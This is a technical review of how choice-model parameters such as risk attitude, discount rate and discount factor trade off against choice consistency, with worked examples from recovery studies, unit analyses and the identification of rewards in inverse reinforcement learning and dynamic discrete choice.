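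So the set that gave by far the most accurate estimates didn't reduce the correlation. Switching gambles reduce the errors in a, but they don't change how a given error in a affects β. More choices don't reduce the correlation either. When Olschewski and colleagues increased the number of choices from 60 to 900, the ordinary correlation rose to as much as 0.91 in absolute value, presumably because the estimates then covered a shorter and straighter piece of the ridge. The errors in both parameters shrank towards zero over the same range, so a strong correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are inaccurate.

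Repeating choices did not improve estimates of β, even though checking whether someone gives the same answer twice is the obvious way to measure consistency. Fifteen choices repeated four times gave estimates that were no better than those from 60 different choices, and often worse, especially for β.

### The units of β

Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2018), in *Psychological parameters have units*, trace the correlation to a problem that a physicist would notice quickly. The exponent in the softmax rule has to be a pure number. If x is in dollars, x^a is in dollars to the power a, and β has to be in dollars to the power −a to cancel this. Two people with different values of a therefore have βs in different units. Stewart and colleagues conclude that comparing them is "meaningless and forbidden", much like asking whether a metre is larger than a square metre. (A similar problem affects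 the discounting of delayed rewards.)

In the example, the currency unit determines which person seems more consistent. With amounts in dollars, the risk-averse person has the higher β, 0.12 against 0.0188, and seems over six times as consistent. Measuring in hundreds of dollars multiplies each β by 100^a without changing any choice probability. The values become 4.78 and 4.72, so the two people seem about equally consistent. In thousands of dollars, the values become 30 and 75, and the risk-seeking person seems more consistent.

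Since 1^a = 1 for any a, β is the log-odds of taking one unit of money over nothing. If amounts are in dollars, β describes a choice between $1 and nothing, but the gambles in the experiment mostly involve tens of dollars. Estimating β therefore requires extrapolating from large amounts to small ones, and the result depends heavily on a. If amounts are in hundreds of dollars, β describes a choice between $100 and nothing, which is much closer to the choices the person faced.

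As a fix, Stewart and colleagues propose converting utilities back to money before applying the softmax rule. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain amount of money that the chooser values as much as the gamble. For power utility, it is the gamble's expected utility raised to the power 1/a. The new rule multiplies β by the difference between two certainty equivalents, so β is always in units of 1/money.

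Olschewski and colleagues give an example that shows why the repair is needed. A gamble pays 80 or 20 with equal chances. Its certainty equivalent is about 48 for someone with a = 0.8 and about 52 for someone with a = 1.2. Each person chooses between the gamble and a certain amount 2 below their own certainty equivalent. With β = 1 in the original model, the risk-averse person takes the gamble 68% of the time and the risk-seeking person takes it 99% of the time, although both gain about 2 in money by taking it. The risk-seeking person would need β = 0.15 to match the 68%. Under the repaired rule, with a β of about 0.37, both take the gamble roughly two-thirds of the time.

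### Four standardizations

Olschewski and colleagues tested this repair against three other ways of putting utilities on a common scale.

- Utility standardization calculates the expected utility of every gamble in the set, then rescales these values so that the worst gamble gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- Outcome standardization rescales the amounts of money so that the smallest in the set is 0 and the largest is 1, and only then applies the exponent.
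- Monetary equivalence standardization is the repair by Stewart and colleagues.
- Variance standardization divides the utility difference in each pair by √(Var[U(x)] + Var[U(y)]), a measure of how much the utilities of the two gambles' outcomes vary.

All four methods greatly reduced the correlation. Utility standardization brought it to about −0.07 and cut the bias in β to about 16% on average, even in the random set. Stewart and colleagues claim that converting to money removes the correlation completely, whereas Olschewski and colleagues still found a weak one. With 180 switching choices, standardizing cut the bias in β from 14% to 4% and its average error from 40% to 14%. Reducing the average error to 10% took 300 choices, and reducing it to 5% took about 900.

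The estimates of a didn't improve in the same way. In the switching set, variance standardization left the average error in a at 12%, but utility standardization raised it to 26%. In the random set, converting to money raised the error from 46% to about 72%. Olschewski and colleagues conclude that a researcher who cares only about risk attitude, and has an informative set of gambles, can reasonably leave the utilities untransformed.

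Some of this improvement in β comes from relabelling the units. In the example, just switching from dollars to hundreds of dollars removes most of the correlation, without changing the choice probabilities or the estimate of a. β then measures consistency over a hundred dollars, which the data determine well, instead of consistency over one dollar, which they determine poorly.

Three of the standardizations change the model and its predictions about behaviour. Conversion to money is the clearest example. In the original model, someone with a = 0.8 and β = 2 who chooses between guaranteed amounts takes $11 over $10 with probability 0.73, but $101 over $100 with probability only 0.65, because an extra dollar adds less utility to a larger sum. After conversion to money, both differences are 1, so the two probabilities must be equal whatever β is.

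Variance standardization makes choices between riskier gambles noisier, and it is undefined for two certain amounts because their variance is zero. Outcome standardization changes the meaning of a by subtracting the smallest amount. Suppose the amounts in a set run from 20 to 100. For a person with a = 0.8, an even chance of 20 or 100 has a certainty equivalent of 57 in the original model, but about 54 when the amounts are rescaled to 0 and 1.

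Utility standardization, by contrast, should not change the maximum likelihood estimate of a, at least when everyone sees the same gambles. For any given a, it divides every utility difference in the set by the same number, and β can be rescaled to compensate. The original model can therefore produce every choice probability that the standardized model can, with the same a. This makes it hard to see why standardization would double the error in the switching set. According to the detailed results, the error barely changed in the random set and fell slightly in the no-dominance set. The most likely explanation is computational, such as the search algorithm or the way the code calculated the range, rather than an effect of standardization itself.

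The version with standardized utilities becomes a different model when people see different gambles, because the best and worst gambles then differ between people and the same standardized β corresponds to different behaviour. Olschewski and colleagues warn that this makes both utility and outcome standardization unsuitable for combining data from people who saw different sets of gambles, or for predicting choices in a new set.

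Their simulations can't show which of these models describes people correctly, because they fitted each model only to choices simulated from that same model. An experiment would have to test the differences in the models' predicted probabilities, such as those for choosing 101 over 100.

### Models in which risk attitude is a ratio

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a utility function whose scale doesn't depend on risk attitude. In a mean–risk model, the value of a gamble is its average payoff minus b times a measure of its risk. Raising b makes the person more cautious but leaves the value of a certain dollar at 1. Olschewski and colleagues note that the closely related mean–variance model has a lower correlation between risk attitude and consistency. But b is hard to compare with the exponents in most published work.

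*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a mean–risk model to train language models to have a chosen level of risk aversion. The fit gives one coefficient on the difference in average payoff and another on the difference in risk, and b is the size of the second divided by the size of the first. Suppose the coefficients are 0.10 and −0.05, so that b = 0.5. Twice as much noise would halve both coefficients, and b would still be 0.5. The noise affects only how precisely the data determine b. Power utility has no such simple ratio, because its parameter a changes every utility nonlinearly.

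### The same trade-off in other models

Cumulative prospect theory, the best-known psychological model of risky choice, adds further parameters to power utility. One controls how people distort probabilities, for example by giving a 1% chance too much weight. Another, loss aversion, multiplies the utility of losses. Olschewski and colleagues expect the extra parameters to make recovery worse than in their simpler model. According to *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, an earlier recovery study by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers found that loss aversion was hard to estimate and that its estimates correlated with the exponent for losses. The same problem affects β, since both parameters multiply a power function.

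Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that parameters are likely to be strongly correlated whenever a model combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. They found high correlations in prospect theory, in the generalized context model of how people categorize objects, and in SIMPLE, a model of free recall.

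Categorization provides a simple example of this. The generalized context model assumes that people compare an object with examples they remember, and that similarity falls with distance d as exp(−sd), where s is a sensitivity parameter. A common version adds a parameter g for how consistently people choose the category with the greater similarity. If a person remembers one example of each category, the log-odds of choosing A over B are g × s × (d_B − d_A). The choices then determine only the product gs, just as they determine only the product of reward scale and β. With several examples per category, the two parameters are not perfectly interchangeable, but they can still be hard to separate.

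Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues show in simulations that these correlations make it harder to detect differences between groups, or associations between a parameter and an outside measure. In the gambling results for the risk-averse person and the switching set, the middle 95% of β estimates runs from 75% below the true value to 309% above it without utility standardization, and from 34% below to 91% above with it. The first range is about 2.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. If estimation error were the only source of variation, a study of group differences in consistency would therefore need almost seven times as many people without the standardization.

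The trade-off can also produce a false difference between groups. Suppose older and younger people are equally consistent in choices over $100, but the older group is slightly more cautious, with an exponent 0.1 lower. With rewards measured in dollars, the older group's β will be about 59% higher, and a researcher who compares the raw values will conclude that older people choose more consistently.

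Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues suggest changing how the model produces errors. One of their remedies, parameter stochasticity, lets a person's parameters vary from choice to choice. In its simplest form for gambles, the person draws a new value of a each time and takes whichever option is better at that value. Someone whose a averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9 would take 50 for certain over a 50% chance of 100 in about 59% of cases, because the gamble is better only when a is above 1. The noise is in units of a, so the scale of utility has no effect. But Olschewski and colleagues point out that such a model can't explain why people sometimes choose a dominated gamble, which is worse at every value of a. Newer versions add another source of error to account for these choices, but it is unclear whether the additional parameter makes estimates of risk attitude better or worse.

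The other remedy is a constant error term, which assumes that people choose the better option except for a fixed proportion of mistakes, however easy or hard the choice is. The size of the utility difference then doesn't matter, so a can't trade off against β. But the model also ignores how strongly people prefer an option, which can make theories harder to distinguish. Zilker (2022), in *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons*, gives the example of a 20% chance of $4 against a 25% chance of $3. With standard parameter values, the $4 gamble has the higher utility under both expected utility theory and prospect theory, but the difference is larger under prospect theory. With a softmax rule and β = 5, expected utility theory predicts that people choose the $4 gamble 53% of the time, and prospect theory predicts 64%. With a constant error rate of 10%, both predict 90%,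 so no number of choices between these gambles could distinguish them. Across her simulations, choice rules that depend on the strength of preference gave substantially stronger evidence for one theory over the other.

Olschewski and colleagues also object that a constant error rate is implausible, because some choices are easier than others, and that earlier experiments have rejected it.

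## Discount rate and choice consistency in choices between delayed rewards

Someone who takes 50 now over 100 in a month may be impatient, or may slightly prefer to wait but choose inconsistently. The usual model describes impatience with a discount rate, k, and consistency with β. A reward of A after D days has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD)

and the softmax rule turns differences in V into choice probabilities. This is hyperbolic discounting. The units of k are 1/days, and 1/k is the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its value. With k = 0.01 the half-life is 100 days, and 100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.3 = 76.9 now. Consistency can matter as much as impatience: *Temporal discounting and smoking cessation*, which estimated k and β together, reports that choice consistency predicted abstinence in smokers who were seeking treatment.

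### Two questions that separate k from β

A single question can't separate the two parameters. Here are two people who answer one question alike and another very differently:

| | k = 0.01, β = 0.05 | k = 0.02, β = 0.108 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present value of 100 in 30 days | 76.9 | 62.5 |
| Probability of waiting when the alternative is 50 now | 79% | 79% |
| Probability of waiting when the alternative is 70 now | 59% | 31% |

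The more impatient person gains less by waiting for 100 instead of taking 50 now, but with a higher choice consistency (β) they can choose to wait as often as the more patient person. A higher β can't produce this match when the immediate reward is 70, because 70 lies between the present values the two people place on the delayed 100. The more patient person prefers to wait and the more impatient person prefers the 70, and β only changes how reliably they act on those preferences.

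The log-odds of waiting are β(V − x), where x is the immediate amount. Subtracting the log-odds at 70 from the log-odds at 50 removes V and leaves 20β. For the more patient person, the difference is 1.346 − 0.346 = 1.00, so β = 0.05. V is then 50 + 1.346/0.05 = 76.9, which gives k = 0.01.

So any two different immediate amounts identify k and β in principle, but the estimates are much better when the amounts lie on both sides of the person's indifference point, the amount at which they would choose either option half the time. For the more patient person this is 76.9. Under the standard large-sample formula, 50 choices at each of two amounts give:

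| Immediate amounts | Spread of k (true value 0.010) | Spread of β (true value 0.050) | Correlation between errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 70 | 0.0046 | 0.023 | 0.84 |
| 67 and 87 | 0.0023 | 0.021 | 0.0 |
| 57 and 97 | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 0.0 |

With amounts of 50 and 70, the researcher has to extrapolate to find the indifference point. The extrapolation depends on choice consistency (β), so an error in β leads to an error in the discount rate (k). Raising both amounts by 17 removes the correlation between these errors and halves the error in k. Spreading the amounts further apart then halves the error in β and barely affects the error in k.

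Researchers don't know a person's indifference point in advance, so their questions usually cover a wide range of discount rates. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, by Kirby and colleagues, has 27 questions in nine groups of three, and each group has its own indifference value of k. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* gives one group as an example: $19 today against $25 after 53 days, $40 today against $55 after 62 days, and $55 today against $75 after 61 days. Someone with k = 0.006 would be indifferent in all three. The same study describes a rule that excludes people whose answers are less than 80% consistent, which removes people with a low β instead of measuring their β. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* adapted the questionnaire to 51 questions whose indifference values are evenly spaced in log k, from about 0.0002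 to 0.2 per day.

The alternative is to choose each question based on earlier answers, so that it adds as much information as possible. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods for doing this. On several popular test problems, a well-tuned set of questions fixed in advance did surprisingly well against them, so adaptive questions are not always much better.

All of this assumes that utility is proportional to money. If utility is x^a, as in the models of gambling, the indifference point becomes A(1 + kD)^(−1/a). Someone with a = 0.8 and k = 0.0078 is then indifferent at 76.9, just like someone with a = 1 and k = 0.01. Under exponential discounting, where V = A × exp(−kD), the indifference points depend only on k/a, so questions at other delays don't help separate k from a. Only the strength of people's preferences then gives information about a, and it gave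 little in gambles.

### When both rewards are delayed

The discount rate k does not affect the value of an immediate reward. If both rewards are delayed, k also shrinks the difference between their values. Under exponential discounting, adding t days to both delays multiplies this difference by exp(−kt), which has the same effect on choices as lowering β.

Under the softmax rule, one choice probability can correspond to two discount rates. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, compare two streams of $15,000 a year, one with an extra $6,000 in year 10 and the other with an extra $5,000 in year 5. People with an annual discount rate above about 4% prefer the earlier bonus. The probability of choosing the later bonus should keep falling as the rate rises further, but it rises again above 19%. At such high rates, the present values of both bonuses shrink toward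 zero, so the choice approaches a coin flip. If β is 1 per thousand dollars, people with rates of 10% and 36% both choose the later bonus 31% of the time.

Apesteguia and Ballester consider this problem less serious for time preferences than for risk. With the delays that experiments typically use, it arises only at implausibly high discount rates. They also analysed real choices by 253 people. The estimated discount rate was 0.27 with the standard model and 0.26 with a model that avoids the problem by putting the noise in the discount rate itself.

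### Eleven models and three sets of questions

*A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* (Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis, 2023) tests how well realistic experiments can recover such parameters. It fits 11 models to each of three existing experiments. Eight calculate a value for each option. They include exponential and hyperbolic discounting, several extensions of these, and an additive model that subtracts a penalty for the delay instead of multiplying by a discount. The other three compare the options' amounts and delays directly.

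| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 262 | 38 | 37 |
| Questions per person | 27 (Kirby's questionnaire) | 380 | 300 |
| Sooner reward | £11–80 now | 100 Australian dollars now | $2–40 in 2–40 days |
| Later reward | £25–85 in 7–186 days | 120–500 Australian dollars in 2–38 months | $4–80 in 4–200 days |

For the recovery test, Ballard and colleagues drew 100 parameter combinations per model from the fits to each experiment. They simulated each combination 100 times and refitted every simulated dataset separately, for a total of 330,000 fits.

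In Study 1, the correlations between true and recovered parameters were only 0.33 to 0.51 for the two simplest discounting models, the exponential and hyperbolic. In four other models, including the additive one, the highest correlation was 0.66, and each of the remaining five had at least one parameter with a correlation as low as 0.02. Ballard and colleagues think that Study 1's 27 questions were too few. With the 380 questions in Study 2, the correlations for the exponential and hyperbolic models rose to between 0.85 and 0.98. Recovery in Study 2 got worse as models gained parameters, and three of the most complex models each had at least one parameter with a correlation below 0.1.

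Study 3 had almost as many questions as Study 2, but recovery was much worse. In the exponential model and several related models, the estimates of at least one parameter correlated negatively with the true values. The questions had been tailored to each person to produce three known discounting effects, not to measure k. In two of the three subsets of questions, most people chose the same option at least 85% of the time. Ballard and colleagues suggest that this flattened the likelihood, since many combinations of k and β predict a strong preference for one option. The sooner reward was also delayed in every question, so k and β could trade off in the additional way described above.

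The priors may have made this worse. In the recovery fits for the hyperbolic model, k had an exponential prior with a mean of 0.5. If delays were in days, a k of 0.5 means a reward loses half its value in two days. For someone who almost always takes the sooner reward, any large enough k fits the choices, so the prior largely determines the estimate.

The additive model had the best predictive score in Studies 1 and 3, partly because it can explain why people are more patient when both amounts are larger. But one of its parameters barely recovered in Study 2. For measurement, Ballard and colleagues recommend the exponential or hyperbolic model with questions like those in Study 2, provided that effects such as greater patience for larger amounts are absent. If they are present, k depends on the amounts in the questions.

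### Estimates for one person from different questions

Study 3 also allowed comparisons of estimates for the same person, because everyone answered 100 questions in each of the three subsets. The 11 models had 37 parameters in total, which gave 111 correlations between subsets. Only 21 had a 95% credible interval that excluded zero. The hyperbolic k correlated credibly for one of the three pairs of subsets. Only two parameters correlated credibly for all three pairs, and both measure a general bias towards the sooner option.

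This is weak evidence that people's discount rates change with the questions. With 37 people, the intervals are wide, and many that include zero also include 0.5. Poor recovery would lower the correlations even if k were stable. If estimates from each subset correlate at 0.5 with the truth and their errors are independent, the two sets of estimates correlate at only 0.25. Ballard and colleagues raise a similar caveat.

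Other experiments have found much better agreement. In *The Role of Prospection in Steep Temporal Reward Discounting in Gambling Addiction*, log k from an adaptive task and log k from Kirby's questionnaire correlated at 0.80 in the control group and 0.87 among gamblers. That study fitted everyone in a hierarchical model, which uses the whole group's data to stabilize each person's estimate. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* gave people the same kind of task repeatedly and found a median intraclass correlation (a measure of how stable differences between people are) of 0.93 for k and 0.91 for β, although β rose with practice. So k and β can be stable, and the disagreement in Study 3 is probably due in large part to its questions.

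Response times may also provide information about discounting. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) fitted a model in which patience is the ratio between the weights on time and money, so noise that affects both weights equally cancels out. Adding response times to the choice data raised the estimated discount factor, meaning less discounting, for almost 90 of the 100 agents. The paper concludes that discount factors estimated from choices alone are slightly too low, but the difference between the two sets of estimates doesn't by itself show which is more accurate.

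### Different recovery for the same model

Two of the 11 models are the same model written with different parameters. The hyperboloid is V = A/(1 + kD)^s, where the extra parameter s sets the curve's shape. The generalized hyperbola replaces s with the product ks. The two models fitted the real choices equally well, apart from tiny numerical differences. But in Study 2, the hyperboloid's s had a recovery correlation of about 0.46, while the correlations for all the generalized hyperbola's parameters were above 0.7.

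The product ks is the rate at which a reward starts to lose value, and it is much easier to measure than s. With k = 0.01 and s = 1, a reward keeps 77% of its value after 30 days and 63% after 60. With k = 0.005 and s = 1.88, it keeps 77% and 61%. The value of s has nearly doubled, but ks has only gone from 0.0100 to 0.0094. The curves separate clearly only at long delays, such as three years, where they give 8% and 3%. (The two versions also had different priors, which may explain part of the gap in recovery.)

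### Rachlin's discount function and its repair

The choice of parameters causes more trouble in another popular model, which the psychologist Howard Rachlin proposed:

V = A / (1 + kD^s)

One interpretation is that people discount hyperbolically over subjective time, which grows as real time raised to the power s. If s is below 1, the second year of a wait feels shorter than the first.

In *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting*, Vincent and Stewart (2020) simulated 200 experiments on the same person, with k = exp(−3), or 0.050, and s = 0.7. Each experiment had 64 questions, eight at each of eight delays from one day to five years, and an adaptive procedure chose the amounts. The errors in k and s were clearly negatively correlated. The simulation doesn't show whether choices can also separate k from consistency, because they fixed the noise at its true value when fitting the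 model.

As with β in gambles, this happens because k is measured in days to the power −s, so its units differ between people with different values of s. The parameter k describes discounting after exactly one day, while most of the information in the experiment comes from longer delays. If we hold the simulated person's half-life fixed at 73 days and raise s from 0.6 to 0.8, k falls from 0.076 to 0.032.

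Vincent and Stewart's repair is to move the constant inside the power:

V = A / (1 + (κD)^s), where κ = k^(1/s)

κ is always in 1/days, and 1/κ is the half-life whatever s is. For the simulated person, κ = exp(−3/0.7) = 0.0138 per day. In the 200 experiments, the errors in κ and s no longer showed the trade-off.

The repair is a reparameterization. Every pair (k, s) corresponds to exactly one pair (κ, s) with the same discount curve, so the two versions give the same choice probabilities and the same maximum likelihood. The repair therefore can't improve the model's predictions or make the estimate of s more precise. When Vincent and Stewart fitted both versions to every simulated dataset, the two estimates of s correlated at 1 to within five or six decimal places, as did κ fitted directly and κ calculated from k and s. Bayesian fits of the two versions needn't match exactly, because independent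 priors on k and s are not equivalent to independent priors on κ and s.

The correlation between errors in κ and s also depends on the delays in the questions. It disappears here because the delays extend well to either side of the half-life. If every delay were between 1 and 14 days, the researcher would have to extrapolate to find this person's half-life, and the errors would correlate positively.

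Researchers can apply the conversion to published estimates, but only if they convert each person's estimates separately. Suppose two people both have a half-life of 73 days, one with s = 0.5 and the other with s = 1. Their values of k are 0.117 and 0.0137, respectively. Converting the averages, k = 0.065 and s = 0.75, gives a half-life of 38 days instead of 73.

Vincent and Stewart note that even κ combines how steeply people discount with how long a delay feels, and choices about delayed rewards can't separate the two. The same problem arises without a power function. *Financial Literacy and the Functional Shape of Subjective Time Deformation* (2026) reconstructs a whole curve of subjective time for each person, but notes that the curve depends on a reference scale k. *Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (2026) uses a version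 in which the discount is exp(−kτ), where τ is subjective time. Doubling τ at every delay and halving k leaves the discount unchanged, so τ and k trade off in the same way as reward scale and β.

### False and missed differences between groups

Vincent and Stewart also simulated comparisons of k between groups. In one set of simulations, the groups had the same κ but different average s. An analysis of k found a difference in discounting, while an analysis of κ correctly found none. With a half-life of 73 days, for example, k is about 35% lower in a group with an average s of 0.8 than in one with an average s of 0.7.

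In another set, the groups did differ in κ, but s varied within each group. Comparing k underestimated the difference or missed it, and this got worse as s varied more. For example, suppose one group has a half-life of 73 days and the other 36.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log κ. The groups then differ by 1.39 standard deviations in log κ. If s averages 0.7 and varies independently of κ with a standard deviation of 0.2, they differ by only about 0.56 standard deviations in log k. A study of k would need roughly six times as many people as a study of κ to detect the difference.

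The false positives are false only if "discounting" means the half-life. Of the two people with a half-life of 73 days, the one with s = 0.5 values a reward at 76% after a week and 31% after a year, and the one with s = 1 values it at 91% and 17%. They discount differently, and the first person's k is higher because that person discounts more over a single day. It would be a mistake to treat this as greater impatience in general, since the order reverses if time is measured in years, with k = 2.24 for the first person and 5 for the second. Comparing people at a stated delay, such as by the value they put on a reward one month away, avoids the problem and doesn't depend on the units.

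### Fixing s at 1

Setting s = 1 turns Rachlin's function into ordinary hyperbolic discounting, with k in 1/days for everyone. This solves the problem of units but biases k if the true s isn't 1. Vincent and Stewart simulated people with various values of κ and s and fitted the hyperbolic model to their choices. Compared with the true κ, the estimates of k had no systematic bias when s was 1, but were too high when s was below 1 and too low when s was above 1.

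The size and even the direction of the bias should depend on the delays in the questions. A hyperbolic curve that matches the person's true discount at delay D has k = (κD)^s / D. For someone with a half-life of 73 days and s = 0.7, questions about a one-week delay give k = 0.028, or a half-life of 36 days. Questions about a one-year delay give k = 0.0085, or a half-life of 118 days. The same person therefore seems more than three times as impatient with the one-week questions as with the one-year questions, even with unlimited data. This could also explain some of the disagreement between question sets. A recovery study of the hyperbolic model wouldn't reveal this bias, because every simulated person would have s = 1.

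Vincent and Stewart doubt that s = 1 is a safe assumption. They cite a comparison by Franck and colleagues that penalized models for extra parameters. Rachlin's function was the most probable model for 34.3% of participants, the hyperboloid for 27.0%, and the hyperbolic model for only 18.0%.

Such comparisons can also go wrong when choices are noisy. *Theory as data compression* (2026) simulated data from a two-parameter hyperbolic model and from constant sensitivity, which discounts exponentially over power-transformed time, with 1,000 datasets per setting. Two common information criteria and cross-validation identified the hyperbolic model less reliably as noise increased. Minimum description length, which favours the model that compresses the data best, almost always identified it. But when the data came from constant sensitivity with an exponent of 1 or less, minimum description length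 still tended to select the hyperbolic model, because the two curves are then so similar. Vincent and Stewart consider exponents below 1, which make later stretches of a wait feel shorter, to be the realistic case. They suggest measuring subjective time in a separate task to establish each person's s before estimating k.

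## Discount factor, reward and noise in sequential decisions

When a choice affects rewards over many steps, β can also trade off against the discount factor, γ, because γ changes the size of long-run values. Suppose someone chooses once and for all between two jobs, one of which pays g more at every step. The difference in value is g + γg + γ²g + ..., which sums to g/(1 − γ). This is 10g at γ = 0.9 and 20g at γ = 0.95. If g = 0.1, a person with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 and a person with γ = 0.95 and β = 0.5 both have log-odds of 1 for taking the better job, which is a probability of about 73%.

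Choices in this task depend only on β/(1 − γ), so γ and β are structurally non-identifiable even though the researcher knows every reward. If the researcher fixes γ at 0.95 when it is really 0.9, the model will fit just as well, but the estimate of β will be half the true value.

### Which delays separate γ from β

In a second choice, the person picks between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after d steps, and the episode ends once they collect the reward. Waiting is worth 2γ^d − 1 more than taking the 1. The table shows how often three people take the better job and how often they wait.

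| | γ = 0.9, β = 1 | γ = 0.95, β = 0.5 | γ = 0.977, β = 0.23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the better job | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Wait 1 step | 69.0% | 61.1% | 55.5% |
| Wait 5 steps | 54.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| Wait 10 steps | 42.5% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| Wait 100 steps | 26.9% | 37.9% | 45.4% |

The delay strongly affects how well the second choice separates the first two people. Even a researcher who knew that one of the two descriptions was correct would need about 5,000 answers to the five-step question to pick the right one 95% of the time, but only about 270 answers to the ten-step question. The person with γ = 0.9 is indifferent at a delay of 6.6 steps and the person with γ = 0.95 at 13.5 steps, so at ten steps they prefer different options. The same principle applied to the immediate amounts in one-off choices about delayed rewards. At 100 steps the later reward is worth almost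 nothing to either person, so the question measures little besides β, and the researcher can then estimate γ from the job choice.

The five-step question has a worse problem, because the person with γ = 0.977 matches the one with γ = 0.9 on both that question and the job choice. Both people's parameters therefore fit data from those two questions equally well, and an optimizer will return whichever set its starting point leads to. The ten-step question doesn't have this problem. Among people who take the better job 73.1% of the time, a higher γ always means more waiting as long as the probability of waiting is below 50%, so only one of them waits 42.5% of the time.

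With 200 job choices and 200 five-step choices, the large-sample formula gives a spread of 0.37 for estimates of β and 0.031 for estimates of γ, with a correlation of −0.91 between their errors. Replacing the five-step choices with ten-step choices reduces the spreads to 0.18 and 0.014 and the correlation to −0.51. The formula only describes the likelihood near the true values, so it does not show the second solution in the five-step design. A recovery study that starts every search at the true values would probably miss it too.

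### A reward for every discount factor

These questions can separate γ from β because the researcher knows that the rewards are 1 and 2. In IRL the rewards are usually unknown. Rawat and Rust describe structural econometrics as an attempt to recover rewards, the discount factor and the chooser's beliefs about the environment from the choice probabilities in each state. This is impossible without further assumptions, even with unlimited data.

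Cao and colleagues prove this for maximum-entropy agents, which take their own future randomness into account. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s. Pick any discount factor γ and assign any number v(s) to each state. The reward

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

then reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, and v(s) is the value of each state to the agent. To see why, add the discounted value of the next state, γE[v(s′)], to both sides. The action value is then v(s) + τ log π(a|s). Dividing by τ and applying the softmax rule gives π(a|s) again, because v(s) is the same for every action in the state.

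If we set every v(s) to zero, the reward is τ log π(a|s), which doesn't contain γ. With τ = 1, an agent that chooses one action 73% of the time and another 27% of the time gets rewards of −0.31 and −1.31 for them. Since all states have the same value, the agent has no reason to prefer one future state to another, and the same reward explains its behaviour at γ = 0 and at γ = 0.99. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly assume a short-sighted agent of this kind.

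They also explain the result by counting. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 rewards to estimate, but only 20 independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves 10 free numbers, one v(s) for each state.

In economics, Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) gives a closely related result. If the researcher knows γ and the distribution of the random components, and fixes the reward of one reference action in every state, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards. Fixing the reference rewards removes the one free number per state but doesn't determine γ, because each value of γ has its own set of rewards that fits the choice probabilities perfectly.

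### Potential shaping

At a given γ, the rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without affecting choices, like a loan at a fair interest rate. Suppose a student with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 can take a job that pays 1 now or a course that pays nothing now and 2 one step later. The course is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the student picks it 69% of the time. If the student also receives a loan of 9 on entering the course and repays 10 one step later, the course pays 9 and then −8. It is still worth 9 − 7.2 = 1.8, so the student picks it just as often.

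In general, shaping assigns a potential Φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward for going from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 10 in the course and 0 elsewhere. Each step adds γΦ(s′) to the reward, and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), which cancels it after discounting. Only −Φ(s) for the starting state remains. It changes the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change.

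Shaping is a different kind of equivalence from the one between reward scale and β. It has one free number per state, whereas scaling has one for the whole problem. Scaling leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged in every environment and at every discount factor, but shaping is neutral only at the discount factor used to set the loan's repayment. If the student's γ fell to 0.8, the original course would be worth 1.6, but the course with the loan would be worth 9 − 6.4 = 2.6. The two rewards therefore fit the observed choices equally well but predict opposite responses to a lower γ.

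### Restrictions that identify the discount factor

To learn γ from choices, the researcher needs outside information about the rewards. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) studies exclusion restrictions, which here means assuming that two choices have the same immediate reward but lead to different futures.

For a simple example, suppose workers decide every year whether to stay in their job or retire. Retiring is final and worth 0, and β = 1. A state's value can then be read off its retirement rate, since P(retire) = exp(0 − V), which gives V = −log P(retire). Workers who stay in job A move next year to a position where 50% retire, which has a value of 0.69. Workers who stay in job B move to a position where only 10% retire, which has a value of 2.30. The log-odds of staying this year are r + γV, where r is this year's reward and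 V is the value of next year's position. If 53.1% of workers stay in job A and 82.8% in job B, the log-odds are 0.12 and 1.57, and the estimated rewards depend on the assumed γ:

| Assumed γ | Reward for staying in job A | Reward for staying in job B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. The workers could be short-sighted and enjoy job B, or they could be far-sighted, dislike both jobs equally, and stay in B for its prospects. If the researcher knows that this year's pay and conditions are the same in both jobs, only the row with γ = 0.9 is still possible. Without an action that ends the episode, the values also depend on γ, and the equation for γ becomes nonlinear and can have more than one solution.

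The estimate relies on the restriction that the two jobs are equally good this year. If job B were better by 0.2 this year, treating the jobs as equal would give γ = 1.02, which is impossible in this model. The jobs' futures also have to differ a lot for the estimate to be precise. With 1,000 workers in each of the four positions, the standard error of γ is 0.09. If job B led to a position where 45% retire instead of 10%, the standard error would be 0.94, and the data would contain practically no information about γ.

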